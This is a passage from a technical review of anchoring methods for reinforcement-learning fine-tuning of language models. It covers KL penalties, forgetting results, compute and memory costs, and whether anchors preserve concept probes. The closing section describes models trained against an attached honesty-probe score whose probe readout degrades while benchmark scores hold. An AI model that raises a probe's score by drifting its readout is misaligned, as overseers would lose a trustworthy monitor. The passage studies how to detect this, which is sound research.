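The evidence for resets is also less clear than it looks. When NVIDIA's researchers extended their first run, its score on programming problems suddenly fell, and a reset restored progress. But each reset also cleared the optimizer's memory of past gradients, so the old reference may not have caused the drop. The researchers don't report a full-length run without the penalty.

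In the 2026 work covered so far, Prasad and colleagues and Elcock and colleagues kept KL penalties with small weights, while the code-generation framework has no such term. Where the penalty is used, it mostly steadies training and only loosely limits how far the answers can move.

### How much reinforcement learning forgets without an anchor

Dropping the penalty does less damage than one might expect, because reinforcement learning forgets little even without it. *Retaining by Doing* compares it with supervised fine-tuning on instruction following, general knowledge and Countdown arithmetic, using Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The gain is the rise in accuracy on the task the model trained on, and the drop is the average fall on the other tasks, including mathematics and two safety tests. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in percentage points:

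| Trained on | Supervised gain | Supervised drop | RL gain | RL drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

The reinforcement learning runs used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.05. Removing the penalty left the trade-off between gain and drop about the same, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. The researchers conclude that the drops were small mainly because the model trained on its own current answers, not because of the penalty. Supervised training on answers from the initial model still caused a lot of forgetting, but regenerating the answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced it to little or none.

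In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) left out the penalty from the start. They used reinforcement learning and supervised training to teach Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct mathematics, science questions and tool use, and to teach a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. They repeated each experiment with dozens of settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach, which amounts to comparing the methods at equal task gain. As the reinforcement learning models improved at the new task, their scores on older ones hardly changed, while supervised models that improved as much got substantially worse at the older tasks.

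Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that reinforcement learning tends to find the solution closest to the base model. Suppose the base model gives three correct answers with probabilities of 10%, 5% and 5%, and is otherwise wrong. A reward of 1 for any correct answer doesn't favour one of them over another, so training can end at 50%, 25% and 25%, a divergence of 1.6 nats from the base model. Supervised training on the third answer alone ends at 100%, a divergence of 3.0 nats. They prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradients with a reward of 0 or 1 reach the closest solution without any penalty for diverging from the base model.

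They also found that $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ on the new task predicted forgetting. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment, and it explained 71% in the language models. When they trained the image model on supervised labels built to solve the task with the smallest possible divergence, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

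Both studies found that this kind of retention doesn't need a KL penalty, but they differ on how much KL divergence explains forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing*, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. After training on general knowledge, the smallest Llama model had diverged less when trained on its own initial answers than on another model's (39 against 48), but it had forgotten more (35 points against 29).

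If the model would stay near the base model anyway, a moderate KL penalty reduces reward only slightly and adds little protection. The penalty should reduce reward more when the task requires a large change, as with the altered arithmetic, but its protection might also matter more then. In a simulation in *Retaining by Doing*, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting once the new task was far enough from what the model could already do.

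The proof in *RL's Razor* also assumes that the reward for each answer is fixed, so it can apply to a frozen reader but not to an attached probe score.

### Computation and memory

Anchors add computation to each update. For a model with $N$ weights, processing a token takes about $2N$ arithmetic operations, and training on it takes about $6N$. Generating an answer and training on it once therefore takes about $8N$ per token without an anchor. A reference model of the same size adds about $2N$ per token because it has to process each answer once. A pretraining mix adds about $6N$ for each token of ordinary text.

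Actual time is different, because generating text one token at a time uses the hardware inefficiently. The last column assumes that generation takes 70% of the time in an unanchored run:

| Anchor | Added operations | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty on the model's own answers | 25% | 10% |
| Pretraining mix, one token per answer token | 75% | 30% |
| Pretraining mix, one token per ten answer tokens | 7.5% | 3% |
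| KL penalty on separate text, one token per hundred | 1% | 0.4% |

These figures exclude the extra compute that attention needs in long texts, and many programs make extra passes that would lower the percentages. An activation penalty on the model's own answers takes no more compute than the KL penalty, since the frozen copy needs to run only as far as the probe's layer. If a frozen copy of the base model already processes each answer to compute the reward, the same pass supplies the probabilities for a KL penalty, so the penalty adds almost no compute.

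Each round of *DAPO* generates 8,192 answers from a model with 32 billion weights. If answers average 5,000 tokens and a GPU performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, a reference model would add about 1.8 GPU-hours per round. Its weights would take up 64 gigabytes at two bytes each. The model in training takes up roughly 512 gigabytes, assuming 16 bytes per weight for the weights, gradients and optimizer state.

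Developers can reduce this overhead in several ways. Kaczér and colleagues trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights, so they could recover the original model by switching the adapter off instead of keeping a second copy. When a penalty covers a fixed set of texts, a developer can also run the base model on them once and store the results. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) describes an anchor with two parts, one computed on a fixed dataset and one on the data used for exploration. Only the second part adds a reference model during training.

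Mixing two losses can also need more memory. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* that standard software stores the intermediate results for both losses if a program adds them in one step. They instead picked one loss at random for each update, with probabilities set by the desired balance, which optimises the same mixture on average. On Llama-3-8B, this gave a better trade-off than training on one loss after the other, with little extra computation. A program can also compute the two gradients in turn and add them, which saves the same memory without the added randomness.

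### A cheap anchor may be a weak one

Nearly all of these comparisons use ordinary benchmarks, which don't test whether a concept's readout still works or whether the model's predictions still depend on the concept. In Fel and colleagues' experiments, models trained on an attached score still had at least 95% of their benchmark average when the original probe's AUROC had fallen to 0.64 or lower.

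An image experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues provides further evidence that benchmark scores are a poor guide to how much a model's activations have changed, at least in the small network they trained. The distance that activations moved during training explained only 52% to 55% of the variation in forgetting, and the relation between distance and forgetting differed from one training method to another.

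The earlier analysis of curvature gives a reason to be suspicious of anchors that don't reduce the reward. An anchor reduces the reward only if it opposes a change that training would otherwise make. If the model can raise a probe's score along a flat direction, a predictive loss barely opposes that change, so it barely reduces the reward and gives almost no protection. A well-aimed anchor that blocks only harmful changes, such as the narrow penalty on a single trait that Liu and colleagues tested, could produce the same task score, so we can't tell from the score alone whether an anchor is well aimed or ineffective.

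A developer could distinguish them by adding the original probe's AUROC to a comparison at equal task gain. In the running example, the developer would train with each anchor at several strengths and pick the runs that made the model equally honest. They would then compare the original probe's AUROC across these runs on the same held-out texts, and remove the honesty direction again to see whether predictions still depend on it. The measure of honesty has to be independent of the probe, such as the MASK benchmark described earlier, because otherwise a run in which the readout drifted could count as one in which the model became more honest.
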